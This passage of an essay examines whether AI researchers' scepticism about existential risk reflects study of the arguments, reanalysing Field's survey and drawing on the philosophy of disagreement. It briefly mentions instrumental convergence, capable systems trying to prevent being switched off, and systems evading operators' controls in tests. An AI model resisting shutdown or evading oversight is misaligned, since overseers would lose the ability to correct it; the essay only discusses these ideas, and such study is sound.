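| Instrumental convergence | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

People who knew the terms were less likely to hold the three sceptical beliefs, but the relationship is weak. Even at the largest correlation, −0.30, knowing about instrumental convergence accounts for only 9% of the variation in whether people think we can turn AIs off. Field marks some correlations as small as −0.10 as statistically significant, but an appendix to the same paper labels one of −0.14 as not significant. Going by the appendix, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.22 to be significant, and only four of the fifteen reach that.

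The correlations in the last column are close to zero, so researchers who knew the terms were hardly more likely than others to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is hard to reconcile with Field's conclusion that lack of familiarity "strongly correlated" with lower assessments of catastrophic risk.

The two statements about catastrophic risk get different results partly because a person can accept both. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. They may well think the danger deserves attention but its loudest advocates exaggerate it.

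### What a few safety researchers do to the correlations

The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of the ten rated the statements. They almost certainly knew the safety terms better than most respondents, and they disagreed strongly with the sceptical statements. A small group like this can create a correlation between knowing the terms and disagreeing with the statements across a whole sample, even if the two are unrelated among everyone else.

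Suppose a share *q* of a sample differs from the rest by *a* standard deviations on one measure and *b* standard deviations on another. If the measures are otherwise unrelated, their correlation is *q*(1 − *q*)*ab*. The significance tests in Field's appendix imply that about 80 people rated the statements, so *q* is about 0.09 for the seven safety researchers. They rated "catastrophic risks are generally overstated" about 1.4 standard deviations lower than everyone else did.

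If the seven safety researchers knew the term "instrumental convergence" better than the other respondents by 1.5 standard deviations (a reasonable assumption, equal to about two steps on the five-step scale), they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17 between knowing the term and believing that the risks are overstated. Field found −0.23. For the belief that we can turn AIs off, they would produce about −0.15 of the −0.30 that Field found. For "should be concerned", they would produce the entire correlation of 0.09.

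The same caution applies to Field's most striking comparison. Only 15% of people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn AIs off, against 41% of the others, but that 15% is only three or four people. The seven safety researchers' average answer was 1.29, which is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. Some difference would probably remain, but fewer than twenty people would be left in the group that knew the term.

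Rerunning the correlations without the safety researchers would show how much they affect the results. Until someone does this, the survey is stronger evidence that AI safety researchers differ from other researchers than that other researchers become more worried as they learn the terms.

Knowledge of machine learning correlated with less worry. People who knew more about Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about. The correlation was 0.28, about as large as any of those with the safety terms. These correlations don't prove that knowledge causes either worry or complacency.

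### Field's reading experiment

A correlation can't show whether reading about AI risk changes anyone's mind, but an experiment can. Field had survey software assign each respondent one of four short texts at random, and respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Three of the texts were warnings:

- Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the essay from which AI Impacts took its own excerpt;
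- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which deals mainly with other technologies;
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic scenario in the near future.

The fourth text, a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. It served as a control because people may change their ratings simply from answering the same questions twice.

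Ratings shifted slightly towards more concern after the readings, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The warnings had no detectable advantage over the WIRED article. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing.

Field suggests that experts hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. A small experiment with a weak treatment would also be likely to produce this result. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so an average shift of a quarter of a point on the five-point scale could easily have gone unnoticed. The reading took less than five minutes, and many respondents had probably met some version of the argument before. Someone who is unmoved by a page by Russell might still change their mind, in either direction, after a month of reading the literature.

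### Groups with a special interest in the subject

Opinions differ much more between researchers who work on AI risk and those who don't than between researchers who have and haven't thought about the subject or learned its vocabulary. In Field's survey, safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.57 to the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics gave 3.27. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed people working on long-term AI risk, and their typical estimates were several times the 5% median in AI Impacts' surveys. However, he asked about AI making the future drastically worse than it could have been, which covers more than extinction.

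Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom found a similar pattern in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013 and described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They questioned people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited authors in AI. On average, both conference groups gave an existential catastrophe a considerably higher probability than the other two groups did.

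People without special expertise can also be very worried, like the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They were interested enough to spend an evening on AI risk, but we can't tell from that whether they had studied the arguments.

Some groups that study AI risk give low estimates. Grace and colleagues summarise a forecasting tournament in which Karger and colleagues asked several groups about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk and 3% among AI experts, but both figures are uncertain enough that they may not really differ. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. They had taken part in a long tournament on existential risks, so it would be odd to call their opinion unexamined.

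Long experience in AI is different from engagement with AI risk. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those with 20 or more years in their current field. Respondents' citation counts made little difference. An experienced researcher may know far more than a safety researcher about how AI systems work but much less about the arguments that AI could cause extinction, and surveys that treat both kinds of knowledge as "expertise" hide this difference.

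### What a correlation leaves undecided

If a better survey found a clear correlation between engagement and worry, the reason might be that the arguments are good and people who study them tend to accept them. Or people who are already worried might be more likely to study the arguments. Grace and colleagues mention this selection effect when they say it isn't clear how to interpret the split in their own results.

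Knowing the vocabulary of AI risk and worrying about it could also share a cause. Field found that opinions came in clusters. People who saw future AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks were overstated, that we could turn systems off, and that we should build AGI soon. People who saw it as an agent with its own drives tended to disagree on each point. Someone who joins a group of friends with the second outlook may pick up its vocabulary and its worries together, without either causing the other.

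Even if engaging with AI risk does make researchers more worried, that doesn't show whether the worry is justified. Much of the writing on AI risk comes from people who think the risk is high, and someone who reads only their side may become more confident than the evidence warrants. A researcher who says "I have thought about this a great deal" hasn't said what they read, or whether it included a critic such as Thorstad.

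Worried and sceptical researchers can each attribute the other's opinion to ignorance. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. When AI Impacts asked 671 researchers in 2023 about people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% said the concerns were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Both explanations could be partly right, since sceptics may not know the arguments and worried people may not know the technology. To test this, a survey would have to measure knowledge of the arguments and of the technology, using questions that have right answers. It would then have to compare the opinions of people who know equally much about one but different amounts about the other.

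## Does a researcher who never considered the arguments disagree with them?

Anyone who claims that most AI researchers reject the AI risk arguments has to decide what to do about researchers who have never said what they think. Five invented researchers show how many different reasons someone can have for not being on the worried side of a count:

- Ruth has studied the arguments closely and thinks they fail.
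- Sam heard a colleague summarise them over lunch and thought they were silly.
- Una has studied them as closely as Ruth has and can't decide.
- Noor works on speech recognition, and it has never occurred to her to ask whether AI could cause extinction.
- Carl trains large models and takes no precautions against a catastrophe. People assume that he thinks one is very unlikely, but nobody has asked him.

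A journalist could describe all five as unworried. But whether each of them disagrees with a worried colleague is a separate question from whether their attitude is evidence that the colleague is wrong.

Some philosophers define disagreement more broadly than others. In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007), Richard Feldman says two people disagree when one believes a proposition and the other believes it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) also counts cases where one person believes a proposition and the other suspends judgment, and adds that it can be useful to count any difference in confidence. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 2% would then disagree with somebody who puts it at 20%, even though both expect humanity to survive. All of these definitions require both people to have some attitude to the proposition.

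### Rejecting the arguments, with and without study

Ruth disagrees with her worried colleagues by any definition. Sam probably does too, but it depends on what he heard. Feldman notes that some disagreements are only apparent, as when two people argue about whether John went to the bank and one means a riverbank while the other means a financial bank. If Sam heard that AI will certainly kill everyone, he can reject that claim and still think the chance is 5%, so his disagreement with his colleagues may be only apparent.

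Feldman is mainly interested in what happens once people who disagree have told each other their reasons. In one of his examples, Early and Late both hear a forecast of rain on the six o'clock news. Early goes to bed, but Late stays up and hears a revised forecast of no rain. In the morning they expect different weather, and both are reasonable because they have different evidence. Once Late mentions the second forecast, it is harder to see how they could still reasonably disagree.

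Sam is in much the same position as Early. Nobody will know whether the rest of the argument changes his mind until he hears it. Ruth has already heard her worried colleagues' arguments, so they can't explain her opinion by saying she doesn't know them.

Suppose that Ruth and one of these colleagues are equally able and have shared all their evidence. Feldman thinks they can't both be reasonable in keeping their opposite beliefs. He imagines a detective with strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did, when only one of them can be guilty. Feldman thinks the detective should suspend judgment rather than pick a culprit. More generally, he argues that a body of evidence justifies only one attitude to a proposition.

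One objection is that people can't share everything. Ruth may have a feel for neural networks that she can't put into words. Feldman answers with another example. Two honest people with equally good eyesight look out over a college lawn, and one sees the dean there while the other sees nobody. Neither can share what they see, but each now knows that the other has evidence as good as their own, and Feldman thinks both should suspend judgment.

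If he is right, Ruth and her worried colleague should usually both end up as undecided as Una. He allows exceptions for cases like astrology, where one side is simply making a mistake. Sceptics and worried researchers can still argue, since each may think the other is making such a mistake about AI risk.

Other philosophers think informed people can keep disagreeing. Bergmann (2009) argues that two people can both rationally keep their views even after full disclosure, in which each tells the other all the relevant evidence they can think of. *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* (2013) objects that complete sharing is unrealistic, because people with different starting points disagree about what counts as evidence and how much weight to give it. Something like this seems to happen with AI risk. One researcher takes an abstract argument about power-seeking seriously, while another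 wants to see an experiment first, and exchanging papers won't settle which standard is right.

Thomas Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, rejects Feldman's conclusion more directly. He argues that one of two equally able researchers can judge the same evidence better than the other, just as one of two equally skilled chess players can win a game. The researcher who judged the evidence correctly may reasonably keep her belief.

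Kelly also explains why Ruth's opinion is worth more to some people than to others. An insurance company charges teenagers more because, as a group, they drive more recklessly. If the company knew exactly how recklessly one particular teenager drove, it would learn nothing more from her age. Similarly, Ruth's opinion can stand in for the arguments when someone hasn't studied them, but someone who has studied them all and also counts her opinion may be counting the same evidence twice. Kelly doesn't regard this as decisive, and in his later paper *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence* (2010) he argues that the rational response depends on all the evidence, not just the distribution of opinion. Still, if the point holds even partly, counts of researchers are most useful to people who haven't examined the question themselves.

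Sam's opinion is weaker evidence than Ruth's, other things being equal. Kelly thinks someone who has looked at the evidence hastily should defer somewhat to someone who has looked at it carefully. But time spent on a question is only one of the things that make a person likely to answer it correctly. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* also lists background knowledge, ability and freedom from bias, among other things, and Sam may know more than Ruth about how AI systems work. That may not entitle him to dismiss the arguments over lunch, but his reaction is at least some evidence of how they strike a person who knows the technology.

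### Studying the arguments and staying undecided

Neither Una nor Noor believes that AI could cause extinction, and neither believes that it couldn't. They could still be in different states of mind.

Jane Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argues that having no belief about a question isn't the same as suspending judgment about it. Her great-grandparents had no belief about whether Google Chrome is better than Firefox, but they hadn't suspended judgment about it. The same is true of questions people can understand. Most people could easily understand the question of whether Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967, but they aren't agnostic about it if they have never considered it. On her account, suspending judgment is an attitude of being undecided about which answer is true. An agnostic about God, for example, has a roughly neutral opinion on whether God exists.

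A person can also consider a question without suspending judgment on it. Friedman imagines a reader who begins to wonder whether Friedman's mother served on the jury in a bank robbery trial in 1970. The plumber calls about a leaky shower, and the reader drops the question. He has considered it and has no belief about it, but he hasn't suspended judgment. A researcher who reads ten pages of a report on AI risk and puts it aside because of a deadline is in the same state. So asking survey respondents how much they have thought about AI risk won't reliably identify those who are undecided in Una's sense.

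People can also avoid a question. Friedman's example is someone so afraid of spiders that he refuses to form any belief about their eyesight. He isn't agnostic, because he isn't interested in the truth and just wants to avoid the thought. Some researchers may avoid the question of extinction in the same way, because they find it upsetting or think an interest in it would harm their careers.

Una disagrees with nobody on Feldman's definition. On the encyclopedia's broader definition, she disagrees with both Ruth, who thinks the arguments fail, and the worried colleague, who thinks they succeed. Kelly argues that when a generally reasonable person believes something on the basis of certain evidence, this is some evidence that the evidence supports the belief. By the same reasoning, Una's indecision is some evidence that the arguments don't settle the question. It should trouble someone who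 is sure of catastrophe about as much as someone who is sure there is no danger.

Una may still lean one way, because Friedman allows that a person can suspend judgment while favouring one answer. If she had to give a probability, she might say 15%, and she would then be classed as worried in a count with a threshold of 10%.

Her indecision may also be out of date. In another of Friedman's examples, someone is agnostic about Martians because there is no way to find out whether they exist. NASA then announces a test that can settle the question. He loses his reason for being agnostic, but he doesn't immediately stop being agnostic. If Una concluded in 2018 that nobody could know yet, and hasn't looked at the subject since, her indecision is evidence about the state of the arguments in 2018.

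### Never having considered the question

Noor, a researcher who has never considered the arguments, has no attitude toward the claim that AI could cause extinction or something comparable. She therefore doesn't disagree with anyone about it, though she might if she read the arguments.

Kelly thinks the difference between possible and actual disagreement can matter surprisingly little. If a tyrant had killed everyone who would have objected to some view, the resulting agreement would be no evidence for it. His more careful example uses Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in which you may take either a closed box or both that box and a visible $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind. In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick reported that the people he had asked were almost evenly divided between taking one box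 and taking both.

Kelly imagines a world with exactly the same arguments as ours, in which everyone who has studied the problem happens, for no deeper reason, to favour taking one box. A student who had carefully worked through the arguments on both sides would be in the same position in either world, and Kelly very much doubts that she should reach a different conclusion because of whom she happened to meet.

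The number of AI researchers who have studied the arguments and rejected them depends partly on chance. Noor might have read them if she had sat next to somebody else at a conference. If a thousand researchers like her read them next year and 600 rejected them, the number of informed sceptics would rise by 600, even though the arguments hadn't changed. So we can't conclude that the case for scepticism is weak just because there are few informed sceptics, or that it is strong just because many researchers have never considered the arguments.

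Those 600 rejections would still be useful to people who can't assess the arguments. Kelly's student doesn't need to count opinions because she has examined everything herself, but a minister or a journalist usually hasn't. For them, the conclusions careful people actually reached are evidence in a way that Noor's possible conclusions are not. *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement* responds to Kelly's challenge on behalf of conciliationists, who think people should move towards the opinions of equally well-placed people who disagree with them. Kelly himself thinks real dissenters are also valuable because people tend to overlook the case for a view that nobody around them holds. Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence would be just as good if nobody had made them, but far fewer people would have considered them.

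Noor's lack of opinion could be evidence in one way. If AI were dangerous, we might expect someone who works on it every day to notice something alarming. Suppose she had a 20% chance of noticing apparent signs of danger if p is true, and a 10% chance if p is false. The chance that she notices nothing is then 80% if p is true and 90% if p is false. Someone who thought p was 50% likely should lower that to about 47% on learning that she noticed nothing. The shift is small, and it disappears if work on speech recognition wouldn't reveal the danger. A thousand researchers like Noor wouldn't justify a thousand such shifts, because they may all have missed the signs for the same reason.

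### Reading an opinion into silence

People can often reasonably treat silence in a conversation as an answer. If someone at a lab meeting says a new model is ready for release and nobody objects, she can fairly assume the others don't think she is wrong.

In a paper quoted in *Silence and Objecting* (2018), the philosopher Sanford Goldberg held that a hearer's silence in a conversation indicates acceptance by default. He thinks people are entitled to assume this because they share a widespread practice and can expect each other to follow it. In his book *Conversational Pressure* (2020), he puts the claim a little differently, saying that the speaker is entitled to assume that silent listeners have not *rejected* what she said. According to Anna Klieber's *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (2024), Goldberg applies this only to conversations in which someone makes an assertion publicly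 and the audience is manifestly silent. Even then, the assumption fails if something else explains the silence, such as oppression or the listener being busy.

Hardly any of this holds for Noor. A book or open letter about AI risk isn't a conversation with her, and she may not know it exists. Nobody can see that she hasn't responded, and she is busy with speech recognition. Papers that state no view on a question raise a similar problem, since their authors usually had no reason to state one.

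Goldberg's principle wouldn't make Noor a sceptic even if she met the conditions, because her silence would put her on either side of the count, depending on who had spoken. If a colleague told her that AI could kill everyone and she said nothing, the colleague could assume that she hadn't rejected the idea. If her manager then called it nonsense and she again said nothing, the manager could assume that she hadn't rejected that view either.

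The principle is also controversial when applied to ordinary conversation. Klieber argues that no universal rule can explain silence, and gives counterexamples in which none of Goldberg's exceptions applies. *Silence and Objecting* criticises Goldberg's theory as too far removed from the actual world. A researcher on a one-year contract may keep quiet whichever side her manager takes, so it would be unwise to infer much from her silence.

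### Reading an opinion into conduct

Carl's work is some evidence that he doesn't think AI might well kill everyone, because people tend to avoid what they think will kill them. But people who infer his opinion from his work could be wrong. A doctor who smokes doesn't necessarily think that smoking is safe, and Carl could have many reasons for carrying on. He may think that somebody else would do his job if he left, or that the danger lies with systems much more powerful than his. He may expect AI to cure diseases and think the gamble worthwhile. Or he may never have thought about the risk, like Noor.

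Conduct is an especially poor guide to whether someone has suspended judgment, because nobody can suspend action in the same way. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a doctor who can't tell whether surgery or medication would be better for a patient. She can suspend judgment, but if she keeps investigating for days, she has in effect decided against surgery for now. Feldman makes the same point with two travellers who reach a fork that isn't on their map, where each may reasonably pick a road without believing it is the right one. Una, too, must either go to work or stay at home, and if she goes to work, her conduct is the same as Carl's.

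Even a high estimate may not affect what one person does. Suppose Carl thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction, and that his leaving would reduce it by one part in 100,000. On his numbers, leaving would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. If his estimate were 0.1%, leaving would lower it by one in a hundred million. A very scrupulous person might still care, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, but few people choose their jobs by such calculations, and most would probably behave the same way at either estimate.

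The surveys give some reason to doubt that researchers' conduct shows what they believe. About half the respondents in the latest AI Impacts round put the danger at 10% or more. Unless a great many of them have left the field, these worried respondents do the same sort of work as Carl. Even if they improvised their answers, their conduct can't show what they really believe, because it fits many different beliefs.

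Rob Bensinger, who in 2021 surveyed people working on long-term AI risk, has offered another explanation. He suggests that inaction in machine learning seems to come less from confidence that AI will go well than from an implicit sense that things go well by default, so nobody needs to change anything without overwhelming evidence. This is his impression of the field, and he thinks a disaster very likely. If he is right, many researchers are neither sceptics like Ruth nor undecided like Una.

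Such a default could be a belief, because people can believe things they have never thought about. Most office workers believe there is no lion in their office. They would say so immediately if asked, they would be astonished to find one, and they act on the belief every morning when they open the door. Noor could have a belief of this kind about AI, in which case she does disagree with her worried colleagues.

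An immediate answer is the weakest sign that someone holds a belief about AI risk, since people will give an opinion even on a law that doesn't exist. It would be better to find out whether the belief affects the person's reasoning. If Carl turns down an easy precaution because he thinks the system is harmless, he is relying on a belief, but if he turns it down because nobody else in the lab bothers, he may just be following a habit. A researcher who believes that AI will go well should also make predictions that fit, for example about how often systems will evade their operators' controls in tests, and should become less confident when those predictions fail.

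If the default assumption that the world will go on roughly as before is a belief, then Carl, and perhaps Noor, are among the people who disagree. Their disagreement wouldn't add much evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because most people make that assumption and would probably make it either way.

| Researcher | Disagrees with a worried colleague? | What the researcher's attitude adds to the evidence |
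|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who rejects the arguments after study | Yes | Real evidence against p for people who haven't studied the arguments; philosophers dispute how much it adds for those who have |
| Sam, who rejects a summary | Yes, if the summary matched what the colleague believes | Some, depending on how much he knows about the technology |
| Una, who has studied them and is undecided | Only on a broad definition | Some evidence that the arguments don't settle the question |
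| Noor, who has never considered them | No, unless she has an unspoken belief that AI will go well | Almost none |
| Carl, whose work seems to imply a low estimate | Unknown until somebody asks him | Very little, because his conduct fits both high and low estimates |

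## Can it be reasonable to dismiss the arguments without studying them?

Sam, the invented researcher who heard a colleague summarise the AI risk arguments over lunch, thought they were silly and went back to work. He may have acted reasonably. People reject arguments for astrology and perpetual motion without reading them, and they would get little done otherwise. But his dismissal can still be poor evidence for a journalist who wants to know whether the arguments are sound.

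### The case for not looking

Suppose Sam comes across fifty alarming arguments a year, about asteroids, solar storms, collapsing currencies and AI, and would need a week to study each one properly. Studying them all would leave him two weeks a year for research. If one in a hundred is sound, he would find a sound one about every two years.

Failed predictions of disaster give a researcher a reason to expect the next one to fail. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and nothing close to that happened. Forecasts about AI have failed too. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

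This record is weaker evidence about extinction than it looks. Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but nobody would be around to record one that came true, so we would see only failures however dangerous the past had been. Warnings about smaller disasters are a fairer test, and some were right. Epidemiologists, for example, warned about a pandemic for years before 2020.

Even with plenty of time, Sam might not trust his own judgment. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes a friend in business who couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments, which means accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even if they dislike it. Alexander thinks most people are better off without this skill. He once read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around near-collisions between planets, and found him convincing.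 He then found a rebuttal convincing, and then the reply to that rebuttal. If cranks and scholars convince him equally easily, he can't judge which of them is right by how convinced he feels.

Alexander's solution is to leave ancient history to the professors, which works well when they agree. Deferring to experts works less well for an AI researcher, because AI researchers are themselves the experts in this case and they disagree with each other.

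Sam could still point out that research fields divide their labour. Someone who works on speech recognition doesn't check the design of the chips she uses, and she could likewise leave the question of extinction to the people who study it. This is a good reason to have no opinion or to adopt the specialists' opinion, but it doesn't support Sam's view that the specialists are wrong.

### Knowing that an argument must be wrong

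A stronger defence of Sam would be that he already knows the conclusion is false. Most people who see a trick proof that 2 = 1 can't spot the division by zero, but they rightly go on believing that 2 and 1 are different numbers. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl extends this reasoning to controversial subjects such as vaccines, global warming and who shot John F. Kennedy in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024).

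His argument has three steps. First, we can know a controversial proposition even when every step of an argument against it seems compelling and we can't find a flaw. Second, if we know something, we should do whatever it gives us a decisive reason to do. For example, anyone who knows that a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink from it. Third, the fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion. So if we know that an argument's conclusion is false, we should disregard the argument. Fantl thinks we sometimes shouldn't engage with such an argument at all.

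Fantl also thinks that a lack of expertise can make it more reasonable to dismiss an argument. An expert who can't find the flaw in an argument should be surprised and take that surprise seriously. An amateur would expect to miss the flaw, so he learns little from missing it. But Fantl allows that an amateur who learns that experts couldn't find the flaw either may no longer know that the argument is misleading.

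The review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that if Sam is an amateur whom bad arguments easily impress, the arguments that first made him confident may also have been bad. The reviewer imagines a novice and an expert who both know something and then meet the same apparently flawless counterargument. On Fantl's account, the expert could lose her knowledge while the novice keeps his, even though he can see that she has lost hers. The reviewer finds this unbelievable and thinks novices who safely ignore clever arguments are really relying on what the experts think.

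Fantl's principle helps Sam only if Sam *knows* that AI won't cause extinction. Fantl admits that we can't use the principle to find out what we know. He compares it to the rule that a gun is safe to fire if it is empty, which is true but dangerous for someone who wrongly believes the gun is empty. Probably no one can know what machines that don't exist yet will do in the way that we know 2 isn't 1. Most AI researchers don't seem to claim such knowledge. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about three quarters of respondents gave extinction or similar disempowerment a chance of at least 1%.

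### Deciding in advance to ignore evidence

Many philosophers regard Fantl's conclusion as a paradox. Saul Kripke presented it in a lecture in 1972, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the version that Gilbert Harman published a year later. If I know something is true, any evidence against it must be misleading. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. So once I know something, I can disregard all future evidence against it.

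In the encyclopedia's example, I know my car is in the car park, and then my reliable colleague Doug tells me he saw a car just like it being towed away. By the dogmatist's reasoning, I can dismiss his report because I know where my car is. I can then dismiss a call from the towing company, and finally the sight of the empty parking space.

Harman answers that new evidence can change what I know. Before Doug spoke, I knew that any evidence against my belief would be misleading. After he spoke, I no longer knew where my car was, so I no longer knew that his report was misleading. Similarly, even if Sam had known before lunch that AI was safe, a good enough argument during lunch could have made him lose that knowledge.

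Kripke noticed that this doesn't stop a dogmatist who thinks ahead. Someone who refuses to talk to Doug never gets the evidence that would end their own knowledge, and neither does a researcher who won't open a report on AI risk. The reviewer of Fantl's book complains that this is an "ostrich epistemology" in which people get knowledge and then hide.

Harman's answer also doesn't cover evidence that is too weak to destroy knowledge. If I know that a coin is fair, a short run of heads shouldn't change my mind, but it would be dogmatic to ignore it, because weak evidence adds up. If each of ten independent observations is 1.3 times as likely with a biased coin as with a fair one, together they favour bias by nearly 14 to 1. A researcher who dismisses each small piece of evidence about AI risk because it proves nothing by itself will never notice if the pieces are strong evidence together.

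The usual case for studying the arguments comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who showed in 1967 that gathering more evidence before a decision maximises expected value, provided that gathering it takes almost no time or effort. A week of reading takes much more, so Good's result doesn't show that Sam should do it.

Sam can therefore defend himself better by citing the effort of reading the papers than by citing what he already knows. That effort is a reason to leave them unread, but not to think they are wrong. If he put the chance of extinction at 5% before lunch and has learned nothing since, he should still put it at 5%.

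### Evidence outside one's own field

Sam knows that people have written a great deal about AI risk and that he hasn't read it. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne thinks that knowing this alone should often make a person less confident. According to Fantl's (2020) review of *Knowing Our Limits*, Ballantyne argues that controversial questions usually have a lot of evidence on both sides, and that a non-specialist probably couldn't answer all the evidence he hasn't seen. He needs a specific reason to discount that evidence, such as knowing that tobacco companies paid for it.

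Fantl replies that a person's total evidence may still support his belief. We don't need to read the Flat Earth literature to be sure that it contains no good argument. Ballantyne accepts some cases like this, but doubts that our evidence is that strong in most disagreements we care about. AI risk looks much more like those disagreements than like the question of the Earth's shape.

Harman gave well-known examples in which evidence a person doesn't have undermines his knowledge. Sanford Goldberg argues in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* that Harman would still have counted the person's belief as justified. If that is right, Sam could be justified in his scepticism without knowing that it is correct. In that case he couldn't use Fantl's principle, which applies only to what people know.

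Ballantyne also worries about experts who judge questions outside their own field. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2019) argues that this is very common and that recognising it should make us more modest. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning 2018) gives the example of Linus Pauling, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize and then promoted the health benefits of vitamin C although medical experts denied them.

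Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist quoted by Field, thinks AI researchers who dismiss AI risk are often judging a question outside their expertise. This isn't obvious, since the subject is AI, but he points out that most AI researchers specialise in one area, such as computer vision, and that a software developer isn't necessarily an expert in cybersecurity.

But the philosophers and safety researchers may be trespassing too. Ballantyne discusses questions that belong to several fields at once. *On "Epistemic Trespassing" and Intellectual Modesty*, a post about his essay, gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable energy, which takes both engineering and climate science. Whether AI could cause extinction depends on how neural networks learn, how well companies secure their computers, and how governments and markets behave, among other things. Almost nobody is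 an expert in all of these. Ballantyne suggests that people from different fields work together on such questions.

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Noah Smith asks who gets to decide which group owns a question. If AI safety researchers own this one, then nearly every sceptic is a trespasser, and almost by definition most of the people counted as qualified will be worried. Levy and Varley offer a more workable standard in *Mind the guardrails*. They think outsiders can often justify giving an opinion if they have relevant skills and evidence, know whom to defer to, and take the existing debate very seriously, so hearing a summary of the arguments over lunch would hardly be enough.

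Sam might answer that AI safety isn't a real field. Ballantyne says something similar about astrologers. He admits that they have evidence and skills he lacks, but he dismisses their claims because he thinks their methods are unreliable. *On Epistemic Trespassing and Intellectual Modesty* points out that this argument only convinces people who already think the field is worthless. To use it against AI safety, Sam would need to know something about how AI safety researchers work, and learning that would take some of the study he wanted to avoid.

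### The courtier's reply

Sceptics can also fairly complain that however much they read, somebody can always tell them to read more before they object. The biologist PZ Myers named this the courtier's reply in 2006, after critics said that Richard Dawkins had attacked religion without knowing enough theology. In Myers's parody, a courtier defends the naked emperor by scolding people for not having read the learned works on his clothes.

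*The Courtier's Reply* (2011), a post on the blog Dangerous Idea, argues that critics need to read the material they haven't studied only if it is relevant to their objection. Someone can see that the emperor is naked without knowing the colour of his imaginary clothes, but a critic whose objection depends on what believers think has to find out what that is.

The same test works for AI risk. A researcher who doubts that machines will ever do science better than people can skip the writing on coherent extrapolated volition, which is about what goals such machines should have. A researcher who says that we can always switch off a misbehaving system has less excuse for skipping the writing on instrumental convergence, much of which is about why a capable system would try to prevent that. He can easily find out whether his objection has a known answer by asking a colleague who has read the literature.

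A critic also doesn't have to answer every step of an argument. If Thorstad is right that the step about power-seeking fails, then the argument he examined fails, even if the other steps hold. AI could still cause a catastrophe in some other way, so refuting that argument doesn't refute the claim that AI is dangerous.

### What a dismissal tells other people

If one alarming argument in a hundred were sound, someone who rejected them all unread would be right 99 times out of 100. An onlooker would still learn nothing about any particular argument from the rejection, because that person would have rejected it whether or not it was sound.

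A likelihood ratio makes this exact by measuring how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that some argument for AI risk is unsound. Suppose that 90% of researchers would ignore the argument if it were unsound, and 80% if it were sound. Suppose also that, among researchers who study it, 70% would reject it if it were unsound, and 30% if it were sound. All four numbers are invented. The last column assumes an onlooker who initially gave the argument an even chance of being sound.

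| What one researcher does | Probability if unsound | Probability if sound | Ratio against the argument | Onlooker's new estimate that it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 47% |
| Rejects it after study | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 30% |

One considered rejection is about as much evidence against an argument as seven independent dismissals, since 1.125 to the seventh power is about 2.3. A hundred independent dismissals would count against the argument by about 130,000 to 1, and it would be absurd to be that confident because a hundred people hadn't read it. But dismissals are rarely independent, because busy researchers who remember the same failed predictions will ignore the same arguments. After the first few, another dismissal adds almost nothing.

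Even a large count of researchers who ignore the argument may not be evidence against it. Suppose a survey found that 88% ignored it. That would be evidence against the argument if 90% of researchers would ignore an unsound argument and 80% would ignore a sound one, but evidence in its favour if those rates were 95% and 88%. Nobody has measured these rates, and a guess that is wrong by a few percentage points can reverse the conclusion.

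Studying an argument makes a person's verdict better evidence only if it makes the verdict depend more on the argument's quality. Someone who reads reports in order to refute them might reject 70% of unsound arguments and 60% of sound ones. Their rejection would be less than 1.2 times as likely for an unsound argument as for a sound one, so it would be weak evidence that the argument is unsound. Someone who has built many AI systems could give a more informative verdict without reading the arguments.

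### Reasons AI researchers have given

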